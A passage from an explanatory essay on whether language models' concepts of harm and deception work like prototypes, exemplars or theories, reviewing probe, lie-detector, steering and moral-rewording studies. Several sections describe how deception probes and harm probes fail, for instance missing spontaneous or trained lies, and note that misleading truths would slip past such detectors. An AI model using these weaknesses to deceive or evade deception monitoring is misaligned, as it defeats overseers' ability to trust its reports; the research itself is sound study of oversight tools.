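Speakers of other languages don't all weight the features the same way. Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, gave translated versions of the stories to Indonesian speakers and analyzed 102 sets of answers. The mistaken nurse scored 4.59, compared with 1.94 to 2.97 in American, Arabic and Hungarian studies. A girl who pretends to be sick to avoid a test, and turns out to have a fever, scored 3.27, compared with 4.67 to 5.95 in earlier studies. Actual falsity seems to matter most to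 these speakers.

Even among English speakers, whether people call a statement a lie can depend on how researchers ask. Adha's dissertation describes an experiment in which only about 10 percent of people said that a man had lied when he tried to mislead federal agents but accidentally told them the truth. When other researchers reworded the two possible answers, 81 percent said that he had lied. The figure was 58 percent when the researchers first drew attention to the truth of his statement. So there is no single human standard for unusual lies that a model could copy.

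In *The definition of lie*, Sweetser (2012) gives an explanation closer to the theory account, in which the meaning of "lie" depends on people's models of how they exchange information. People believe that speakers normally try to share what they know, and a liar exploits that expectation. This belief explains why people group these three features together, which a list of weighted features doesn't.

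### Harm as a comparison

On the counterfactual comparative account, a widely discussed definition of harm, an event harms someone overall if that person would have been better off without it (Hanna 2015, *Harm*). This definition doesn't refer to typical features of harm. To apply it, we need beliefs about causes so that we can work out what would otherwise have happened.

The definition can therefore cover harms that don't look like harms. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes an automated system that overlooks an operable brain tumor in a scan, after which the patient dies. Nobody attacks the patient, and the system's mistake is an omission. But if a doctor reading the scan would have found the tumor in time, the patient is worse off because of the system.

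It can also count an act as harmless when it looks harmful. In another of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The collision would have injured him much more severely, so the car did not harm him compared with doing nothing. Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt. But the car would have hit the obstacle within 8 seconds, and it is designed to give drivers 10 seconds to take over. Whether the car harmed Bob depends on which alternative we compare its action with and on what he would have done in those 8 seconds.

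A standard difficulty for the definition is preemption, in which one cause produces a bad outcome before another cause can. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) gives the example of Alice, who robs Bob of his golf clubs when he would have lost them anyway. Since he is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, the definition implies that she didn't harm him. In a more serious case from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone bombs a refugee camp that it has misidentified as a rebel camp, when the rebels were about to kill all the refugees anyway. The definition implies that the bombing did the refugees no harm, which few people would accept.

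Beckers and colleagues repair the definition in two steps. First, their test for causes lets us hold some facts as they actually were. In the drone case, we can hold fixed that the rebels never killed the refugees and ask what would have happened without the bombing. The refugees would have lived, so the bombing caused their deaths. Second, they compare the outcome with a default level of well-being instead of with what would have happened otherwise, so an event causes harm if it causes someone to end up below that default.

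People can disagree about the default. The dead patient's family may compare the outcome with what a human doctor would have achieved. The hospital may compare it only with outcomes that were possible under its policy of using the system, which is more accurate than doctors overall. Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage because it shows what the two sides disagree about. It also means that the definition alone can't decide such a case. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes a different solution, giving priority to the alternatives that are relevant in a situation.

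A more basic objection is that there may be no fact about what would otherwise have happened. *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* argues that this is so in most ordinary cases of harm. The philosopher Ben Bradley, quoted by Beckers and colleagues, called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and suggested replacing it. If philosophers can't agree on what harm is, a model trained on human writing may well pick up parts of several theories.

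### A true statement chosen to mislead

In another of Coleman and Kay's stories, John is dating Mary and asks her whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats her answer as an attempt to deceive but not as a lie, because on the traditional definition a liar has to say something she believes to be false. Some philosophers count such answers as lies. Ordinary people seem to distinguish among them, since Weissman and Terkourafi (2018), in *Are false implicatures lies?*, found that participants strongly rated only a couple of types of misleading implication as lies.

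Suppose a model has learned about deception from just three cases. We can write each case as three digits that show whether the statement is false, whether the speaker believes it is false, and whether the speaker means to mislead. A plain true statement is 0,0,0 and the nurse's honest mistake is 1,0,0. The denial about the cake, the only known deception, is 1,1,1. The new case, Mary's answer, is 0,0,1.

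These predictions use the formulas from the first section, with c set to 1 and one unit of distance for each feature that differs. Mary's answer is 1.5 units from the average honest case, (0.5, 0, 0), and 2 units from the known deception, so the prototype model gives a probability of deception of about 0.38. The exemplar model gives about 0.21, because Mary's answer is only 1 unit from the plain true statement and 2 units from each of the other cases.

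Now suppose the model also learns one misleading truth labeled as deception. The average deception becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1), only one unit from Mary's answer, and the prototype model's probability that her answer is deception rises to about 0.62. The exemplar model's rises to about 0.69, because it has stored an identical case. A model that treated intent to mislead as decisive would have classified Mary's answer as deception from the start.

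The polite guest, at 1,1,0, tests the opposite mistake. He says something he knows to be false but isn't trying to fool anyone.

| Statement | Known deceptions | Prototype | Exemplar | Intent is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary's answer (0,0,1) | Cake denial | 0.38 | 0.21 | Deception |
| Mary's answer (0,0,1) | Cake denial and one misleading truth | 0.62 | 0.69 | Deception |
| Polite guest (1,1,0) | Cake denial | 0.62 | 0.42 | Not deception |
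| Polite guest (1,1,0) | Cake denial and one misleading truth | 0.38 | 0.45 | Not deception |

The extra case also changes the prototype model's estimate for the guest, because it moves the average deception toward true statements and so away from his case. The exemplar model's estimate for him hardly changes, because the new case has nothing in common with his.

The numbers show how both kinds of similarity model can fail on cases that are easy for someone who knows what deception is for. They depend on the choice of features, the equal weights and the value of c, so they don't predict what any real language model would do.

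### The mistakes to expect

A model that used a prototype would do worst on cases that lack the usual features. If its summary of harm came mostly from violence, poison and theft, it might not recognize the harm in an overlooked tumor or a pension form that an adviser never sends. It would also wrongly flag surgery and crime novels, which share many features with violence. More training data wouldn't necessarily help, because a thousand more typical cases would leave the average unchanged.

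A case can also have the typical features of a concept without being an instance of it. Lies often do harm, so a prototype of deception could include harm as a feature. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a study of deception by language models, uses labeling instructions that exclude responses that openly recommend something harmful but misrepresent nothing, as well as ordinary mistakes and contradictions. A model with a prototype of deception could easily get these cases wrong.

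If a model's concepts work like exemplars, its mistakes would depend on which cases it saw in training. It might recognize a rare kind of fraud because its training text described several examples in detail, but miss a more common kind that people seldom write about. Adding a labeled case would correct its judgment of similar cases but change little else, as with the polite guest. So we could infer little about one kind of deception from a good result on another.

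Repetition would make this worse in a model that counts every occurrence of a case, as GPT-J seems to do with word endings. Suppose the model in the illustration has stored the two honest cases ten times each and the cake denial and the misleading truth once each. The exemplar model's probability that Mary's answer is deceptive falls from 0.69 to 0.18, even though it has stored an identical deception. The prototype model's probability stays at 0.62, because repeating both honest cases equally doesn't change their average. Raising the exemplar model's sensitivity, c, to 5 brings its probability up to 0.94.

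A theory could generalize much further than prototypes or exemplars. A model whose theory defined deception as an attempt to give someone a false belief could apply that definition to a misleading chart, or to a true but misleading remark in an invented language, without having seen anything similar. But if the theory were wrong, the model would misjudge every case of the same kind, however many examples it had seen. For example, if its theory required a false statement, it would miss all deception that used only true statements.

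Researchers disagree about which theory of deception is right. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) notes that some philosophers don't require the deceiver to know that the belief is false, and that some count letting a person go on believing something false. On the broadest of these views, the nurse could have deceived the doctor, so the illustration's "honest" label assumed a narrower view. Anyone who labels training cases for a model also has to choose a theory, and a model that learned the labels perfectly would learn that theory too.

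Even with a correct theory, a model needs the facts of the case. Mary would use the same words if she hadn't seen Valentino for a month. A model given only those words, with no information about her date with him, would have to code her answer as 0,0,0 and classify it as honest on any of the three accounts. The theory does at least show which facts to look for, namely what Mary knew and why she chose that answer. For harm, the missing facts are often about something that never happened, such as what Bob would have done if he had been warned.

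### Good ratings and reliable verdicts

Reliability is how often a model classifies cases correctly, including poor examples of a concept. A model can match people's typicality ratings and still be unreliable, or be reliable without matching them.

In the illustration, before they have an example of a misleading truth, both similarity models give the polite guest a higher probability of deception than Mary. Adha's participants also rated the guest higher than Mary when they judged lying (5.25 against 3.22). The models' order therefore matches these ratings, but it is backwards for who tried to deceive. Lowering the threshold for deception wouldn't help, because any threshold low enough to include Mary would also include the guest.

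The intent rule, by contrast, treats the cake denial and Mary's answer the same and can't rank one as a more typical deception than the other, so it would match human ratings poorly. It would still classify both correctly if given the facts about intent.

A model's judgment could be unsafe under any of the three accounts, and good judgment wouldn't guarantee safe behavior, since a model that recognizes deception could still deceive. A test made up mostly of typical cases could hide a model's failures on unusual ones. If 98 of the 100 deceptions in a test are flat denials like the one about the cake, and two are misleading truths, a model that misses only those two still catches 98 percent. Someone who knew this and wanted to get a deception past the model would choose a misleading truth.

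## What probes find about harm and deception

If a model had one summary of harm, we would expect its hidden states to share a signal across phishing, poisoning and racist abuse. If it relied on separate stored cases, there might be no such signal. Researchers have used linear probes to look for this signal in open models. Most of them wanted to detect harmful requests or dishonest answers with little compute, so many of their results are about how to design probes rather than whether concepts behave like prototypes, exemplars or theories.

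### Training and testing a harm probe

To build a harm probe, a researcher runs harmful and harmless requests through a model and records a hidden state for each. The state usually comes from the last token, where it can reflect the whole request. Training sets a weight for each number in the hidden state. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results, and labels the request harmful if the total passes a threshold.

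The probe and the prototype account both use weighted features and a threshold. But the researcher chose this form for the probe, so its success isn't evidence that the model uses a prototype. Stored exemplars of harmful and harmless requests could also lie on opposite sides of the probe's boundary.

Probes do very well on the easiest test, which uses requests held back from the collections that supplied the training examples. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), a study of Llama 3.1 8B, reports scores of 83 to 99 percent on three collections and concludes that safety information is present in the hidden states "in linearly separable form". But its probes had 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on one of this model's hidden states needs only about 4,000, so the probes may have computed much of the distinction between safe and harmful requests themselves.

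In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a harder test. They trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, using everyday instructions from the Alpaca collection and harmful requests from one of two other collections. They then tested the probes out of distribution, on requests from collections that differ systematically from the training ones. The table gives the percentage of these requests that the probes labeled correctly for two of the models.

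| Model | Harmful training requests | Held-back requests | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 85.6 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

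The third row has the best results on harmful requests of all 14 combinations. Each new collection contains only one kind of request, so a probe that labeled everything harmless would get 0 on HarmBench and 100 on Dolly. Part of the collapse to near-zero scores could therefore come from a badly placed threshold. A probe might still score most harmful requests above most harmless ones, which accuracy doesn't measure.

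Wang and colleagues then investigated what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short sequences of words, correctly classified 84 to 100 percent of held-out requests, usually more than 95 percent. If counting words is nearly enough, a probe's high score on the same test can't show that it found anything deeper. They didn't compare the classifier with the probes on new collections, so it's unclear whether word counts would have failed as badly there.

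In one experiment, GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests to make their content harmless while keeping their structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labeled 63 to 92 percent of these rewritten requests as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded them again to remove the style of the originals, the probes correctly labeled 83 to 100 percent as harmless.

The probes also reacted to trigger words. They flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless requests that contained alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. But trigger words can't explain most of the errors on cleaned requests, because words like "bread" aren't alarming. In many cases the style of the instruction must have been enough for the probes to flag the request.

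### Failures that come from the training data

A probe can fail like this even if the model represents harm perfectly. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and the second is 3 for questions and 0 for commands. If every harmful request in the training set is a question and every harmless one is a command, the average hidden state is (1, 3) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones.

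A simple probe uses the difference between these averages as its weights, so it adds the first number to three times the second. The harmful training requests score 10 and the harmless ones score 0, so the threshold is halfway, at 5. The probe therefore misses a harmful command, (1, 0), which scores 1, and wrongly flags a harmless question, (0, 3), which scores 9.

If the researcher then adds equal numbers of harmful commands and harmless questions to the training set, the averages become (1, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), and their difference is (1, 0). The probe now classifies all four kinds of request correctly, even though the model hasn't changed.

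Wang and colleagues found some evidence that their own probes failed for this reason. When they asked three of the models whether requests were harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5 to 100 percent of the requests in four collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. They conclude that the models understand harm but the probes don't use that understanding. But none of the four collections contained the cleaned requests, and a model that judged by style could also have done well on the originals.

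They also drew a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, on which harmful requests and their cleaned versions fell close together. This is weak evidence that the model treats them alike, because such a map shows the directions in which hidden states vary most and can hide a smaller difference, like the one in the first number of the example.

The best evidence that training data can be at fault comes from lie detection. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier probes on true answers from Llama 3.3 70B and on false ones it gave while playing characters such as a flat-earther. Both kinds of answer were placed after the same instruction to play the character. The probes had AUCs between 0.33 and 0.90. AUC here is the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing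 and 1 is perfect.

To find out why, they built a test in which the false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true answer broke it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, meaning they tended to rank false answers above true ones. These probes had apparently learned to track whether an answer follows instructions, since true answers usually do.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on simple facts and on questions that came with an instruction to answer wrongly. It scored 0.976 on the characters and 1.00 on the formatting test. A similar probe trained without those questions had scored 0.885 and 0.105. The model was the same, so the improvement came from the probe's training. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes passed all the tests for known cues but scored only 0.17 on the characters, so there are probably other misleading cues that nobody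 has identified.

Probes for other concepts can also detect more than surface wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to identify which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B got every part of the answer right 60 percent of the time, compared with 36 to 39 percent for three text-only classifiers. The probes scored 94 percent on ordinary requests, so misleading wording still caused many errors.

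Detecting harmful responses in practice may not require hidden states. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested detectors on harmful and safe responses from Qwen2.5 32B. Four kinds of probe reached AUCs of 0.965 to 0.982, while two language models that read only the text reached 0.995 and 0.996. The probes took much less compute to run.

A probe that reacts to the word "kill" acts like a crude prototype of harm, but that prototype may exist only in the probe. To learn about the model's own concept, researchers need to control for style and then check whether what the probe detects affects the model's judgments.

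### A general harm signal and what remains

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes for 55 kinds of harm, such as employment scams and weapons, on Llama 3.1 8B. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95 percent of the variation across the 55 sets of weights.

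This looks like a single summary of harm, but it could instead reflect style. Every probe used ordinary Alpaca instructions as its harmless examples, so any stylistic difference between these and the harmful requests would affect all 55 directions. Each probe also learned from only ten harmful requests. On new collections, the combined probes were correct about 65 percent of the time.

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by matching each harmful request with a harmless one of similar form and topic. For example, they paired a request for a campaign ad that impersonates a candidate to mislead voters with a request for one that accurately presents a candidate's positions. They wrote 100 pairs for each of 11 risk categories and another 100 that mixed the categories, and used them on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5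 7B.

For each category, they subtracted the average hidden state of the harmless requests from that of the harmful ones, which gave a harm vector for the category. They did the same with the mixed pairs to get a general harm vector. They then removed the general part from each category's vector:

remainder = v − (v · u)u

Here v is the category's harm vector and u is the general harm vector, scaled to length 1. If v is (3, 2) and u is (1, 0), the general part is (3, 0) and the remainder is (0, 2). The remainder is always at right angles to general harm in the layer where it was computed.

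Park and colleagues tested what a remainder does by adding it to the hidden states of 100 harmless requests and asking the model whether each request could cause harm. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence made the models most likely to answer yes. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The effects were weak or absent for the other five categories, including malware and fraud. This order was very similar across the three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

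Within each model, the remainders all had the same length when added. The weak results therefore show that a change of that size isn't enough by itself to make a harmless request seem harmful. But using equal lengths may have magnified a remainder that is normally tiny, so we can't tell how much each one contributes to ordinary judgments.

The remainders also affected refusals, but less consistently. In Qwen2.5, the remainder for hate raised the share of requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1 percent of the time. The remainder for illegal activity raised harmful judgments by 5.1 points and caused refusals 7.1 percent of the time.

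In a third experiment, Park and colleagues added a remainder at one layer and measured its effect on later ones. In most cases, it moved the later hidden states toward general harm, and moved them more than random directions did. The models may therefore use signals about particular kinds of harm to judge harm in general.

Researchers can split any set of vectors into a general part and remainders, so the split isn't evidence for any account of concepts. The interventions are more informative. If harm were one summary along one direction, a remainder should carry only the topic, and adding it shouldn't make a harmless request seem harmful. The results fit this prediction for malware and fraud but not for hate and adult content.

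Several overlapping summaries would explain both results if hate speech had its own summary, different from the general one. Exemplars would explain them about as well, because stored cases of hate speech would also have their own average. The experiment averaged over 100 requests at a time, so it can't show whether the model stores individual cases. The results therefore count against the simplest single-summary account, but they don't favor prototypes over exemplars.

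A theory could also fit these results, because adding the remainder for hate may make a request seem to contain abuse, which a model with a good theory of harm would be right to call harmful. None of the categories tests harms that a model could recognize only by working out what would otherwise have happened, such as the overlooked brain tumor.

It's also unclear whether the general vector represents harm or just what developers have trained models to refuse. The 11 categories include tailored financial advice, which covers retirement planning, and political campaigning, which covers lobbying. Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. Qwen's low refusal rates suggest that harm and refusal can be separated, but the vectors could still contain some of both.

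*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) uses another method and describes a similar mix of broad and narrow signals. One internal feature covers nearly every category of harm. Others distinguish what someone is doing (such as creating or distributing something), how the request frames it, and the type of content involved. The broad feature contributes less than its coverage suggests, because many narrower ones cover the same cases. This set of features resembles a prototype's list of weighted features more than a single direction does, but a model could also use such features to compare a request with stored cases.

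### Producing harm and recognizing it

A signal common to many kinds of harm also appears in models' parameters. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each parameter contributes to harmful responses and to ordinary tasks. They then zeroed the parameters that mattered for harmful responses but little for ordinary tasks. These were only about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

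The models then produced far fewer harmful responses and kept most of their other abilities. Their ability to follow instructions declined most, partly because they refused more often. To test whether different harms depend on the same parameters, Orgad and colleagues removed parameters chosen using examples of one kind of harm, such as malware, and measured the effect on other kinds, such as hate speech. They left out training examples that belonged to both kinds. The removal also substantially reduced harmful responses of the other kinds.

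This is stronger evidence of something shared than a successful probe, because it comes from changing the model and observing what it does. But it concerns only the ability to produce harmful text. The altered models could still recognize harmful requests, refuse them and explain what was wrong with them. The parameters that mattered most for these abilities were largely different from those that mattered most for producing harmful text.

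The result is therefore little evidence about how a model decides that something is harmful. A person could likewise lose the ability to write a convincing scam without losing the concept of fraud. Removing the parameters disrupts harmful responses, but the parameters aren't a complete mechanism, because they couldn't produce those responses by themselves.

Safety training may be partly responsible for the common mechanism. In versions of OLMo 3 7B saved during training, the ability to produce harmful responses became easier to separate from other abilities as safety training went on. Removing the parameters also made models refuse more harmless questions about finance. Safety training may have grouped these topics because models should handle them cautiously, whether or not models treat them all as cases of harm.

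### One deception probe or several

Researchers have asked whether one probe can detect every kind of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on pairs of instructions. The two instructions in each pair contained the beginning of the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the...", but one told the model to pretend to be honest and the other told it to pretend to be deceptive. The probes had to tell from the model's hidden states which instruction it had received. The researchers left out the end of each statement so that the probes couldn't learn to detect whether the statement was true.

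Researchers wrote pairs for 16 types of deception, including white lies, concealment and partial truths, and wrote other pairs that varied only the wording. They then tested the probes on ten collections of honest and deceptive responses from Gemma 2 9B.

| Choice of probe | Average AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 | |
| One probe for all ten collections | 0.721 | 0.032 |
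| The best type-specific probe for each collection | 0.797 | 0.108 |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that anyone who needs to detect deception should decide which types matter most and build probes for those. But they chose the probes in the last row after seeing how all of them did on each collection. Picking the best of 16 raises the average even if the probes differ only by luck, so 0.108 is an upper limit on the gain a user could expect.

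The probe that did best on one half of a collection was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. On new tests generated for each of 16 types of deception, the matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 types, compared with about three by chance. Matching probes to types seems to help, but unevenly.

In a separate analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variance in AUC, compared with 2.7 percent for the layer and 2.5 percent for the factual statements. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0 percent. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. But these percentages also depend on how widely each factor varied. The statements were all simple facts, while the instructions covered very different kinds of behavior.

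The variance figures are relevant only to probe design. The same is true of most of the low AUCs, because probes trained on examples from the test collections reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The hidden states for those nine collections contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses, but the general probes did not capture it.

The similarities between probes are more relevant to concepts. The probes for the 16 types of deception fell into four clusters, and probes in the same cluster tended to give similar scores to the same responses. One cluster contained the probes for evasion, exaggeration, white lies and three other types, while the counterfeiting probe was in a cluster by itself. This could mean the model has several summaries of deception, but it could also reflect similar wording in the instructions.

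The probes for partial truths and overt lies were in the same cluster. We would expect this if the model's concept centered on intent to deceive, since Mary's misleading answer about Valentino and the denial about the cake share that intent. But the average correlation within this cluster was only 0.53, so the two probes may often have disagreed. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly detect a signal common to all deceptive intent. Neither a single prototype nor a set of separate ones clearly fits these results better.

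### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Probes trained on instructed deception may learn to detect that a model is following instructions. A model that deceives without being told to could have quite different internal activations. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two kinds of deception in Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt described a situation and stated a relevant fact, and a user then asked about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to deceive. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the responses to the incentive prompts were deceptive.

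Luikham computed the direction from honest to deceptive responses for both instructed and spontaneous deception, then compared the two directions. Their cosine similarity was 0.52 for deception by fabrication and 0.44 for deception by omission. Unrelated directions would give about 0.01. The two kinds of deception therefore have something in common in this model, but their directions are far from identical.

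Probes trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception with a balanced accuracy of 0.98 (the average of the accuracies on honest and deceptive responses). Probes trained on instructed deception reached at best 0.89 on spontaneous deception. The gap between the two directions was much larger when a probe also had to distinguish fabrication from omission. Probes trained on instructed deception then correctly classified only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications and 39 percent of spontaneous omissions, although they recognized almost all honest responses.

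Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that learns to find them can also find the more obvious ones. This explanation concerns the training data and would hold whether the model used a prototype, exemplars or a theory. The common direction is somewhat more informative because it counts against entirely separate representations of the two kinds of deception, but a single summary, overlapping exemplars or a theory about intent could all produce it.

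Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B that detected instructed deception much better than spontaneous deception. The overall AUCs were 0.94 and 0.98. When they compared deceptive and truthful responses to the same prompt, the AUC was 0.90 to 1.00 for instructed deception but only 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous deception. At the threshold they used in practice, the probes flagged 9 percent of the spontaneous cases for the smaller model and 2 percent for the larger one.

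This failure didn't show in the overall scores because spontaneous cases made up only 9 percent of the smaller model's deceptive responses and 4 percent of the larger one's. But some of these cases were debatable. In one, the "deceptive" response disclosed a serious security failure in nearly the same words as the truthful response. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore don't take the result as strong evidence that the probe is broken. Luikham filtered the spontaneous responses before using them, which may have left clearer cases and could explain some of the difference between the two studies.

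The labels are even harder to settle when researchers train a model to say something false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that the model may come to believe the false statement, or may repeat it without any contrary belief. In either case the model isn't lying on the usual definition, so a lie detector that doesn't flag the statement hasn't failed.

Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models. Each version revealed a hidden belief in its written reasoning but denied it in its answers. One assumed that the user was a woman but said it had no information about the user's gender. The median balanced accuracy of two kinds of probe and a detector based on word probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 on lies that models were instructed to tell to 0.50–0.65 on the lies of these trained models. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82,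 partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning gave the belief away.

This decline is harder to explain by bad labels. It shows that these detectors depend on whether a model was instructed or trained to lie, but not that models have separate concepts for the two kinds of lie. A detector could have learned a cue that accompanies being told to lie, as the earlier probes learned one that accompanies following instructions.

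### Detecting deception and controlling it

A direction that detects deception may not control it. Luikham tested this by adding directions to the model's hidden states as it generated responses. The table shows the average deception score, from 0 to 100, that GPT-4.1 mini gave the responses. In the column headings, "instructed" and "spontaneous" refer to the prompts used to derive the direction.

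| Prompts | No push | Toward honesty, instructed | Toward honesty, spontaneous | Toward deception, instructed | Toward deception, spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to fabricate | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Incentive to omit | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Told to fabricate | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 | | |
| Told to omit | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 | | |
| Told to be honest (fabrication score) | 0.0 | | | 78.3 | 22.4 |
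| Told to be honest (omission score) | 1.1 | | | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Directions from instructed and spontaneous deception each changed behavior in the other setting. Those from instructed deception usually had the larger effect, except on prompts with an incentive to omit information. For detection, by contrast, training on spontaneous deception transferred better.

Probes worked best on the tokens of the response, but the directions that controlled behavior best came from the last token of the prompt. A probe for spontaneous deception trained on that prompt token had a balanced accuracy of 0.53, barely above chance. Cacioli's experiment with numbers had the opposite result, a direction that worked for detection but hardly at all for control.

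Averaging could explain how a direction can control deception even where a probe barely detects deception. If two groups of people differ in average height by one centimeter, knowing a person's height barely helps you guess their group. But the averages still show which group is taller, and adding 30 centimeters to someone's height would make an obvious difference. Luikham found the directions by averaging many hidden states and then adjusted their length before adding them, so a difference too small to classify single responses could still have a strong effect.

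Some of the effect may also come from disturbing the model. Pushing toward honesty with the instructed direction turned 97 percent of spontaneous fabrications into responses that the judge rated as mostly honest, but random pushes did the same for 35 percent. The gap is large, though the experiment tested few fabrications and only one model.

These interventions changed whether the model deceived, but not whether it would classify someone else's statement as deceptive. A model could apply its concept of deception in the same way before and after the intervention, much as Orgad's altered models could still explain why a request was harmful.

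## Judging reworded and unfamiliar moral cases

A probe can pick up the wrong cue even when the model has the right information. A more direct way to study a model's moral concepts is to edit a case so that its moral meaning changes, then check whether the model's verdict changes too. If a model compares cases by their wording, a small edit to the wording should have little effect on its verdict, however much the edit changes what happened.

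### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's ratings at 0.95. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues took 30 of those scenarios and changed a few words in each. In one, a person who cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him" now does it "to shave him".

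They asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both sets to four models. One of these, CENTAUR, is Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about ten million answers from psychology experiments. They warned in the instructions that strange words were not errors.

| Rater | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Own ratings, original with reworded | Average change in rating |
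|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| CENTAUR | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners 2.6 and the same campaign for rightfully convicted prisoners −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini rated them 3.86 and 3.81. People disapproved of taking a shortcut to win a marathon (−2.51) but not of running on the course to win it (1.22), while GPT-4o-mini rated them −3.8 and −3.9. People's average rating changed sign between versions in eight of the 30 scenarios, and GPT-4o-mini's did so in none.

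Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalize by similarity of wording rather than meaning. This describes GPT-4o-mini fairly well. We would expect this behavior from a model that stores exemplars, since the scenarios come from published studies and each reworded version closely resembles its original. But a prototype of wrongdoing built from typical words could produce much the same ratings, so the result counts against theories without favoring exemplars or prototypes.

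The drop in the correlations is less dramatic than it looks because all the original acts were clearly good or clearly bad. None had an average human rating between −1.96 and 2.4, so a model could score close to 1 just by telling good from bad. GPT-4o-mini's ratings also changed in response to some rewordings. Its rating for setting traps rose from −3.96 to −1.59 when the victims changed from stray cats to rats. Llama's and CENTAUR's ratings changed more. After correction for multiple tests, their correlations between original and reworded items didn't differ significantly from people's, but a separate comparison found that the rewording affected these models differently from people.

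Some of the new scenarios are also very odd, such as closing an elevator door on "an elderly mosquito". People rated helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection" at 1.76, so some of them probably misread it. Neither problem explains why GPT-4o-mini rated running a marathon as morally wrong.

### Newer models and other kinds of change

No one seems to have published a rerun of these 30 scenarios on newer models. The most direct defense of newer models' moral reasoning is Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), which instead uses MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good answer should cover. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, open-ended answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had scored only 68 to 72 percent. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write the lists themselves, their lists covered 84 to 89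 percent of the philosophers' points.

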